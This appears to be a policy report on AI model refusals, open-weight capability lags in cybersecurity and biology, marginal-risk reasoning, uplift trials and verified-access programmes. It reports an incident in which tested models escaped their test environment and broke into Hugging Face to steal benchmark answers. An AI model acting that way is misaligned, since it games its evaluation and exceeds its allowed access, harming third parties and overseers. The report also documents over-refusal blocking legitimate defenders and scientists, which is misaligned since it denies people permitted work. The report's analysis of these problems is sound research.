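In late August Z.ai published the complete GLM-5.3 model, which has 753 billion parameters. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes its licence as close to the permissive MIT licence, apart from one clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence itself.

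The delay doesn't seem to have made the released model less capable or more restricted. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, published with the parameters, lists the same security scores the company announced before the delay and describes no safeguards added in the meantime. Z.ai may have strengthened the model's refusals without mentioning it, but if so, the change had little effect, since GLM-5.3 answered all 1,290 requests in *CyberDualEval*.

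The model card compares GLM-5.3 with other models on three security benchmarks. In CyberGym, a model must find a flaw and trigger it. ExploitGym has 869 tasks that require a working exploit, and the table gives the number solved under two-hour and six-hour time limits.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
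| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

The fifth row has two names because the sources disagree about which model earned the scores. The model card attributes them to Fable 5 with its fallback model, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the first two to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is more likely, because Fable 5's fallback for security requests, Opus 4.8, scored only 40.0% on ExploitBench.

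GLM-5.3 did not lag at finding flaws, but CyberGym no longer separates the models well, since all six scored between 77% and 85%. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind the best closed models at building exploits, and ahead of Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 solved almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours as in two, so a short test can underestimate a slower model. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model generates text, so these hours are not clock time.

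Z.ai's own results deserve some suspicion. It had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for programming, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Z.ai's ExploitBench figures seem more reliable. CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8, and the joint test measured 32% for Kimi K3, all within three points of Z.ai's figures. If GLM-5.3's score is as accurate, it came close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. GLM-5.3 would then be a little over four months behind, and would have nearly matched the April jump that AISI hadn't been sure open-weight models would repeat.

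GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, and Z.ai wrote that the model's security abilities grew faster than expected. Z.ai also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel. This is the company's own count, but it suggests that the models can find flaws outside benchmarks too.

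AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" once people have a model's parameters. AISI hardly needed to reverse it in its own tests, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused little to begin with.

### Biology

SecureBio puts closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones. Marshall and colleagues take this figure from Epoch AI, which compared models in May 2026 on a general index of ability, not on biology. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science blog post, reports the same estimate and adds that the gap had not changed since January. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Epoch's earlier estimate was six months to a year.

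Open-weight models could well lag closed ones by less in biological knowledge than they do in general. Zhang cites a test from August 2025 in which OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In November 2026, Reflection ran four of SecureBio's knowledge tests on thirteen open-weight models, and the best scored far above human experts.

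| Test | Questions | Human experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The first three tests give credit only for selecting every correct statement and no wrong one, which partly explains why the experts' scores look so low. Even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3% on the human pathogen test.

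Closed models probably still lead in biology. In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biology filter off, and it was the best model or one of the few best on every knowledge test. SecureBio now publishes a biology index built with the same method as Epoch's general index. This index would allow a proper estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, as long as SecureBio can test the closed models without filters. It did so with GPT-5.5 and, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards.

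High scores on knowledge tests don't mean a model can guide a beginner. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only Beam or Kimi K3. A specialist gave zero to nine of the ten plans written with Beam and eight of the ten written with Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 plan scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

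Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is too small to support that, and the one high score, 56, is a reason for concern because a rare success in biology could do great harm. Nobody carried out any of the plans in a laboratory, so even that score doesn't show that the plan would have worked.

In biology, the most capable open-weight models aren't always the most willing. Reflection also ran the *BioTIER* prompts and found that Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous ones and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, a discrimination score of about 0.62. Another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts. GPT-oss 120B refused 61.3%, compared with 47.1% when Marshall and colleagues tested it. The difference is probably partly because Reflection used different models as judges. The remaining ten models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3,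 refused at most 35.9%, so someone looking for a knowledgeable, permissive model still has several to choose from.

Chemistry has no comparable estimate. GLM-5.3 scored highest in Reflection's run of WMDP-Chem, but Reflection tested no closed models.

### What a lag in months means for someone who was refused

AISI and CAISI estimated what the closed models can do, but the public gets those models with the filters on, so an anonymous user doesn't face the lag they measured. On exploits, all three open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' test succeeded on more of the risky requests than any closed model did. The measured lag applies more directly to people with verified access, who would give up some months of progress by switching to an open-weight model.

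Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. If Opus 4.6 could already do a job in February, GLM-5.2 could probably do it in June, and the refused person loses only the time it takes to switch. But in July, the best closed models managed a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine for about half of the flaws, while Kimi K3 managed none.

Reliability also matters more outside a test. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten runs, and the best closed model completed it in seven. Kimi K3's nine failures cost only money on a practice network, but each could expose the intruder on a real network that is monitored. Kimi K3 is therefore a much better substitute for the closed model against a small organisation with an unmonitored network than against a bank.

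The lag is also a rough guide to how long a refusal can delay someone. If open-weight models keep trailing by the four to ten months that AISI has measured since 2025, someone with a security task that only the best closed models can do today will probably, within a year, be able to download a model that can do it. An attacker with a long-term plan can wait that long, but a company in the middle of a break-in needs help immediately. The company may not need the newest model, though, because much of the work after a break-in is reading logs and unscrambling malware.

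## What a willing model adds to what the requester could already do

A permissive model matters only as far as its answer helps someone do more than they could have done without it. If the same instructions are in a library book, a refusal makes very little difference. Refusal rates and capability lags therefore can't show on their own how much the differences between models matter. That requires comparing the model's help with the requester's other options, which only a few studies have done with real people.

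### Marginal risk and its baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of marginal risk, which is the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. To estimate it, an analyst describes the threat and who is behind it, the risk without open models, and the defences already in place. The next steps are to look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

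In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made easy for non-experts to produce. The judgement on software is now out of date. They knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is harder to justify now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which builds complete exploits on its own.

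The size of the marginal risk also depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds a lot to what a person could do with a search engine, but less to what they could already do with GLM-5.2. A developer who always compares a new model with the latest rival could call every release safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. For example, if each release raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the one before, the chance would more than double after eight releases. Anthropic's security classes have the same weakness, since a request to find a software flaw counts as low-risk once other widely available models can do it.

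Z.ai has set out its approach with Concordia AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits of publishing a model, including its use by defenders on their own machines, against its marginal risk. They accept that a developer can't monitor a published model, and conclude that a lower level of ability should trigger concern than for a closed one. They also expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. Z.ai has a commercial reason to count the benefits generously, but the lower trigger goes against that interest.

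People who try to apply this approach lack basic data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers often can't tell how far a published model has spread or what people do with it, which makes it hard to weigh the model's harms against its benefits.

### What a refusal prevents and what it costs

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk of a model against its benefits. The same reasoning can cover both, if the analyst applies it to everyone who asks:

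attacks prevented = malicious requesters × (chance of success with the refused answer − chance of success with the next best source)

legitimate work lost = legitimate requesters × (chance of success with the refused answer − chance of success with the next best source)

In this example with invented numbers, 10 malicious and 10,000 legitimate people ask a strict model the same kind of question in one year. With the model's answer, 10% of the malicious requesters and 90% of the legitimate ones would succeed. The model refuses them all, and they look for help elsewhere.

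| Next best source | Malicious requesters succeed | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requesters succeed | Legitimate tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | 10 × 6% = 0.6 | 60% | 10,000 × 30% = 3,000 |
| A willing open-weight model | 9% | 10 × 1% = 0.1 | 87% | 10,000 × 3% = 300 |

Once a willing model is easy to reach, the refusal prevents a sixth as many attacks and a tenth as much legitimate work. The number of legitimate tasks lost per attack prevented changes much less, from 5,000 to 3,000. Easy switching therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of a strict safeguard, but it doesn't show that the safeguard does more harm than good.

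The number of legitimate tasks lost per attack prevented changes far more if one group switches more easily than the other. Suppose all ten attackers move to the open-weight model, but half the legitimate users can't, perhaps because their employer forbids it, and have to rely on web search. The refusal then leads to 1,650 lost tasks and still prevents only 0.1 attacks, which is 16,500 lost tasks per attack prevented. If instead every legitimate user switches and half the attackers don't, the ratio falls to about 860.

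Whether any of these trade-offs is worthwhile depends on the attack. Few people would give up 5,000 legitimate tasks to save one website from vandalism, but many would give up far more to prevent a pandemic. This is one reason the same refusal rate can be too high for software requests and too low for virology requests.

A refusal can make investigators' work harder if the attacker moves to a private copy of an open-weight model, which leaves no record with a provider. The chance of success also varies with the attacker. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and practical skill still holds them back. Organised groups can act on the same information more easily because they can pool skills and equipment. States probably gain the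 least in relative terms, because they can already do so much, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers measure how much a model adds beyond the next best source by giving one group a model and the internet, giving another only the internet, and comparing the results. The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

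Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use both language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

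The participants received goals, safety training and access to a fully equipped laboratory, but no biology instruction. They had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table compares the results with the researchers' assumptions when planning the trial and with predictions by specialists and experienced forecasters.

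| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks was well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

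Less strict measures favoured the models. The group with models grew its cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that people with models would succeed 1.4 times as often on a typical task of this kind. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean people with models succeeded less often, to 2.62.

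Participants did best with models on step-by-step procedures such as growing cells. They struggled most with choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents, because the models often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show what sterile technique and healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

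The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured what fairly willing models add, which is the right quantity for the calculation above. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in a real attempt, so the trial could overstate what novices could achieve alone. It could also understate the models' effect, since they might help with that work too.

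### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work that needs no laboratory. The study used eight sets of difficult biology tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

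Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, which is a large gain. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for the odds of a correct answer.

People with models did better than people without them on seven of the eight tests. On a test of practical virology they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people without models and 22.2% for expert virologists using the internet. On a test about human pathogens they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% and 31.0%. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the models.

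The exception is a long virology exercise in which people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. All of them had received the published paper that describes the method, and a model adds little for someone who already has the key source. The exercise was an imperfect test, though, because the models didn't receive the paper, some refused, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

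Almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, but some may have been refused without mentioning it, and anyone refused by one model could ask another. The result is also weak evidence about safeguards in late 2026, because the models dated from 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which had a stricter classifier gate.

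Zhang and colleagues think a refusal often deters people less than a plausible wrong answer would, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. A wrong answer keeps an attacker away from the next best source, but it would also mislead a vaccine researcher who asked the same question, who might lose months of work without learning why.

### Why the two trials differ

The simplest explanation is that models help more with knowledge than with hands-on work. Chan and colleagues conclude this in their review, but they warn against comparing effect sizes across such different studies. A written answer is right or wrong when the participant submits it, but in a laboratory one mistake can ruin a week's work, and the person has to notice the mistake before a model can help fix it.

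The tasks also differ in how much the novice needs to know already. Specialists wrote the questions in the computer-based trial, so participants could start from a precise technical description. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Even in the computer-based trial, participants who were completely sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without.

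Hands-on work can't fully explain the laboratory result. Choosing DNA fragments mostly involves analysing sequences, yet the laboratory participants got poor help with it from models. In the computer-based trial, people with models scored 77.8% on a DNA-fragment task, compared with 16.7% for people without them. Those participants could program, and the two tasks weren't identical, so either difference could explain why models helped more in that trial. If skill at using models is the cause, the laboratory result may not hold for long, because people are getting more practice and newer tools handle sequences better.

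Some researchers think the practical barrier is weaker than the laboratory trial suggests. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, scientists overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. The same analysis concludes that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from ordered DNA. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but the Cambridge trial suggests that it may not be enough.

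Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists. This is a serious gap, because people with some training can ask sharper questions and spot wrong answers, so they may gain more from a model than complete beginners do. A trial that shows little benefit for novices could therefore miss a larger benefit for trained people. The little evidence available comes from written tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

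### From a proof of concept to an exploit

In security, researchers can measure what a single answer adds by giving it to an agent and counting the attacks that work. Saebo and colleagues did this to check their grades for proofs of concept, which run from 1 (far from an attack) to 4 (almost an attack). They tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each model tried to build the same exploits with and without a working proof of concept, using up to five million tokens per attempt.

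| Model | Grade of the proof of concept | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Neither model built any exploits from the grade 1 flaws, with or without help. At grades 3 and 4, both models also used far fewer tokens when they had the proof of concept, so it saved money as well as raising the success rate.

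DeepSeek gained most at grade 4, as expected from the grades. MiMo gained more at grade 3, but it had little room to improve at grade 4, where it already succeeded on 21 of the 27 tasks by itself. When given the proofs of concept, the two models performed almost equally well, with 43 and 44 successes out of 51.

Suppose ten attackers each want to exploit one grade 4 flaw, and a strict closed model refuses to write the proof of concept. Based on these results, the refusal prevents about four exploits if the attackers use DeepSeek instead, and about two if they use MiMo. A refusal prevents fewer exploits when the alternative is stronger, so its value can fall even if the company doesn't change its model.

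Those figures are upper limits. Saebo and colleagues supplied proofs of concept they had already checked, whereas a closed model would sometimes write one that fails. The flaws are also public, so many attackers could find a proof of concept without asking any model. An agent did all the work, so the experiment doesn't show how much a proof of concept would help a person with little skill.

The experiment also shows that judging models one at a time can be misleading. A closed model that writes proofs of concept but refuses exploits looks fairly cautious on its own. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, answered 87% of requests for higher-risk proofs of concept. But someone could finish the work with an open-weight model that refuses almost nothing, and the closed model would have contributed much of the result.

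### What the trials imply for gaps between model families

None of these studies compared how the same people did with a strict model and a permissive one. In both biology trials, participants could use models from several developers and switch between them. The security experiment used two open-weight models that rarely refuse. A difference of fifty percentage points between two models' refusal rates therefore can't yet be used to estimate how many attacks are prevented or projects delayed.

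The trials put an upper limit on how much these differences could matter. Someone refused by every model can still use the internet, so refusals can remove at most the advantage that models give over the internet alone. For novices in a laboratory in 2025, that advantage was probably small, and Hong and colleagues think it unlikely that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of more than 2.6. For written biology it was much larger. The advantage has probably grown since, because today's models are considerably better, but refusals prevent less than this limit when one family refuses and another doesn't.

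Reflection's small test came closest to comparing model families. Novices planned a virus reconstruction with either Beam or Kimi K3, the more permissive of the two. The Kimi K3 plans scored higher overall, but mostly because of a single plan. Different people used each model, and nobody worked without one. The test can't show whether the difference came from the models' willingness, their ability or chance.

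### A trial that would compare strict and willing models

Software security is the easiest field to start with, since a computer can grade the work and participants can attack test copies on a sealed network. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on repairing software flaws that could serve as a template. Each participant repairs two programs by hand and two with a language model, with 30 minutes for each and web access throughout. Some participants repair a given program by hand, while others repair it with the model. Researchers can then compare each person's results with and without the model, which matters because skill varies so much in this field.

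A trial of refusals would need five conditions, with each participant doing different tasks under each one, in varying order:

| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Web search only | What people can do without a model |
| A closed model with its filters on | What a strict model leaves them able to do |
| The same closed model with its filters off | What the refused answers would have added |
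| An open-weight model that rarely refuses | The value of the next best source |
| The closed model with its filters on, plus freedom to use anything else | What people do in practice after a refusal |

The most useful result would be the difference between how well people do with the closed model with and without its filters, when they are free to switch models. For attack tasks, that difference is the benefit of refusing, and for repair tasks it is the harm. The trial should include beginners, working programmers and security specialists, because the result could differ for each group. Developers would have to cooperate by turning off their filters, as OpenAI has done for SecureBio, or by providing a version with looser safeguards, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

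Biology would be harder to study because people can't unlearn a laboratory technique between conditions, so each participant would have to stay in one group. If about 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, as in Cambridge, a standard calculation gives roughly 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Five groups would need about 1,600 people, ten times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Researchers could recruit fewer people by choosing easier tasks or by counting completed steps, which showed differences in Cambridge that the final outcome missed. They could also compare only three of the conditions: web search, the unfiltered closed model, and the filtered model with the option to switch. Recruiting trained biologists for one of the first such trials would be worth the expense, since nobody knows how much they gain from using a model.

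## Where refused users go: defenders, scientists and attackers

How much a refusal prevents depends on what the refused person does next, and no trial has measured that. The evidence so far, most of it about defenders, consists of a few incidents, complaints from people whose work a model blocked, and announcements by companies that caught someone misusing their models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

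In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset and spent a weekend collecting credentials and moving through the company's internal systems. The security team wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

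Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Forlini reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

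Hugging Face didn't yet know which model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible: GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skill on ExploitGym with its usual filters off. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the software around the test to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face held the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them. In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to the unreleased model and describes the actions as unintended.

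Delangue argued that attackers respect no guardrails, but this attacker had none because its developer had switched them off for a test, which weakens the lesson. The incident shows what a closed model can do without its filters, but nobody knows whether the filters would have stopped it.

The rest of the lesson still holds, because the filters blocked a victim's analysis in an emergency, whoever the attacker was. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the episode made "the strongest case yet" that unequal access to models is harming software security. That weekend, the attacking side had a leading closed model without its filters, while the defenders could only get closed models with filters on. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its verified access programme.

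### OpenCode

The second incident is less well documented. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, and its hosted service, Console, stores customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On the night of 16 October 2026 an intruder got into an old system and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console's users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Attackers were still trying to get in two days later.

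Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, a Ukrainian news report, concludes more broadly that companies without verified access to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks. This is plausible, but the report names no model that refused and no request that a filter blocked. The Hacker News and Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, describe the breach in more detail and don't mention refusals. It is also unclear what OpenCode's team used instead. So the case is a weak second example of what happened to Hugging Face.

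### Security workers who met a refusal

The news site TechCrunch interviewed security professionals about refusals in July 2026. A Russian report that draws on those interviews, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), describes several responses.

Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, thinks refusals push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. Some teams have switched. An employee of a smartphone component maker without verified access said the model stops working as soon as it recognises a security task. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, argued that testers need exploits to confirm flaws.

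Crowdfense finds software flaws and builds exploits for them. Its technical director, Paolo Stagno, said his colleagues use the best closed models mainly for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. To look for flaws and write exploits, they use models on their own machines so that the material never leaves the company, since an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Other researchers weren't much bothered by filters, because they use AI only for preparation and find the flaws themselves.

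Crowdfense's reason for using local models has little to do with refusals, and Hugging Face also valued keeping its data in-house. Some defenders would therefore run open-weight models even if closed ones answered every request. Counting every security team that uses GLM as a customer turned away by Claude or ChatGPT would overstate the effect of refusals.

Individual complaints show what kinds of work the filters catch:

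- In April 2026 Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to their code. Claude Code blocked the request.
- AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a refusal to explain how a malicious software package steals access tokens. The malware went after Claude Code's own users.
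- In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complains that most prompts to Opus 4.8 ended in a block. Anthropic referred the developer to Cursor, and Cursor replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to large customers first.

These complaints prove that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The second complaint is hard to defend as a deliberate safety margin. People who get an answer have no reason to write about it, and nobody knows how many of the complainers' other requests were answered. Some refused users may also have switched to another model without complaining. The benchmarks are a better measure of how often models refuse harmless work, but they can't show what people do afterwards.

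### Who can get verified access

Both companies offer people like these a way to regain access to their models. Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the program's July rules, under which verification could lift blocks on high-risk dual use but not on prohibited uses. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email Anthropic sent to an approved customer in September, lists basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) and searching for security flaws for rewards as work that the filters would no longer block by default.

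The table compares Anthropic's three current tiers with OpenAI's two, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | What it leaves closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |
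| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Activities that Anthropic bans for everyone |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Some higher-risk work |

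Anthropic's programme covers the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Even at the programme's highest tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious aim.

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. A penetration testing firm needs one public proof of its competence, such as a recent credit for a published flaw. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier.

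Some defenders can't qualify for looser safeguards however well they document their work. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security team in a country that Anthropic considers risky may therefore be unable to qualify, and an open-weight model is its obvious next choice.

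Approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless the organisation applies separately to work for clients. This matters to small companies and hospitals without security staff, which usually hire someone else to defend them. OpenAI addresses this through a group of approved partners. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes them using the company's security models on their customers' systems.

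Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends to most companies, does not reduce refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Defenders with Blue access who want fewer refusals can go back to GPT-6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues found in September that approved accounts met no refusals with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that may not hold for Blue users who upgrade to GPT-6.2.

Users can lose access as arbitrarily as filters block requests. As of August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not explain the result. The company also withdrew Blue access from some individuals after correcting an error in its own verification process. It apologised and invited some of them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

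Neither programme can help much in an emergency if a company has to wait for access. The agent at Hugging Face did its damage over a weekend, so a two-day wait would have taken up most of the time in which access could have helped. A company has to apply before an attack, just as it has to set up a local model in advance, and few organisations that have never had a serious break-in are likely to do either.

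### Refusals after approval

Verified users still complain of refusals and inconsistent answers. According to Antipov, industry representatives say they have sent the same request on different days and received a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal. Zhang and colleagues were also refused when they ran Claude from approved accounts.

Some of these refusals may be due to set-up, because approval often isn't enough to turn on access. In most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator has to assign the access to particular people or workspaces. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until someone enables it for the right project, and a request sent with a key from the wrong project gets the ordinary safeguards.

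OpenAI suggests that customers check their access by asking the model for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. It warns that a refusal doesn't prove access is missing, because the model may have reached a limit that applies to approved users too. Customers therefore can't tell whether the filter, the model or the settings caused a refusal. Researchers who collect complaints from verified users can't tell either, unless they see the account's settings.

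### Scientists

When a model refuses a biologist's request, the company that made it often chooses the replacement model. Anthropic switches such requests from Fable to Opus 5, so a scientist may get worse answers without leaving Claude. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models in August.

OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

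There is much less public evidence on where scientists go after a refusal than on where security workers go. Patrick Boyle's account for LatchBio of his frustration with AI for bioengineering is typical in that it doesn't name a replacement. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory equivalent of the Hugging Face disclosure, with a blocked task, a substitute model and a result. Scientists may be putting up with the weaker model or doing the work by hand. They may also be using open-weight models without mentioning it, since a paper's methods section doesn't cover the models that refused.

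Verified access programmes for biology are mostly for institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations whose research purpose fits their mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, diagnostics and supervised teaching. Applicants answer questions about background checks, channels for reporting misconduct and who is responsible for insider threats. They must report any misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable life sciences model, has a separate application, and OpenAI's *Request access* limits the model to eligible institutions.

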